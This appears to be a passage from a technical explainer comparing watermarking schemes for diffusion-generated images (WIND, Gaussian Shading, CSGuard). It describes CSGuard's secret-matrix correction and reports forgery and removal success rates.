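To test forgery, Arabi and colleagues passed images through a different version of Stable Diffusion 2. The correlation with the original noise fell from 0.888 to 0.166, below their threshold of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.166, Gaussian Shading would still recover about 206 of the 256 bits, enough to accept the image.

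This protection depends on the company keeping its model private. When the proxy is the same model, the error of 0.62 that Lee and colleagues measured corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69, which would pass the threshold.

*CSGuard* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that forgeries succeeded against WIND every time, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy for SDXL. The paper doesn't give the threshold. If the detector simply chose the closest noise pattern, the result would be unsurprising, because identifying a pattern requires much less accuracy than ruling out a forgery, and a correlation of 0.166 is about 20 standard deviations above that of unrelated noise.

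CSGuard, their own method, ties both generation and inversion to a secret matrix A. During roughly the last 40 per cent of the generation steps, it replaces each estimate z of the clean latent with

z′ = z − A⁺(Az − y)

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, and y is the product of A with an earlier estimate. This makes Az′ equal to y, which fixes 80 per cent of the latent's dimensions for the remaining steps. The company's detector makes the same correction during inversion, with y computed from the image. Someone without A follows a different path and recovers less accurate noise. The corrections add less than 1 per cent to the computing time.

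With SDXL as the company's model and Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy, CSGuard accepted 28 per cent of forgeries, compared with 100 per cent for Gaussian Shading. All the reported rates are multiples of 1/32, so each test probably used 32 images, which gives the 28 per cent a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. CSGuard's threshold was also stricter than the usual one for Gaussian Shading. The share of bits read correctly is better evidence. For forgeries, it was 70 per cent with CSGuard and 89 per cent with Gaussian Shading, though CSGuard also lowered accuracy on genuine images from 100 to 96 per cent.

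The matrix gives little protection against a proxy from the same family. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy, 88 per cent of forgeries succeeded against version 1.5 and 94 per cent against version 2.1, although the forger didn't have the matrix. Apparently the corrections alter the path too little to prevent forgery when the models are so similar. Applying the corrections to 90 per cent of the steps reduced forgery of SDXL images almost to zero, but the detector also failed to recognise genuine images.

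Neither method rules out removal. Regenerating an image with a diffusion model lowered WIND's correlation only from 0.888 to 0.824, but Arabi and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable attacker could still remove the watermark. Purification with DiffPure reduced CSGuard's detection to 75 per cent. Another removal method reduced it to 6 per cent, but also considerably weakened the image's match with its prompt.
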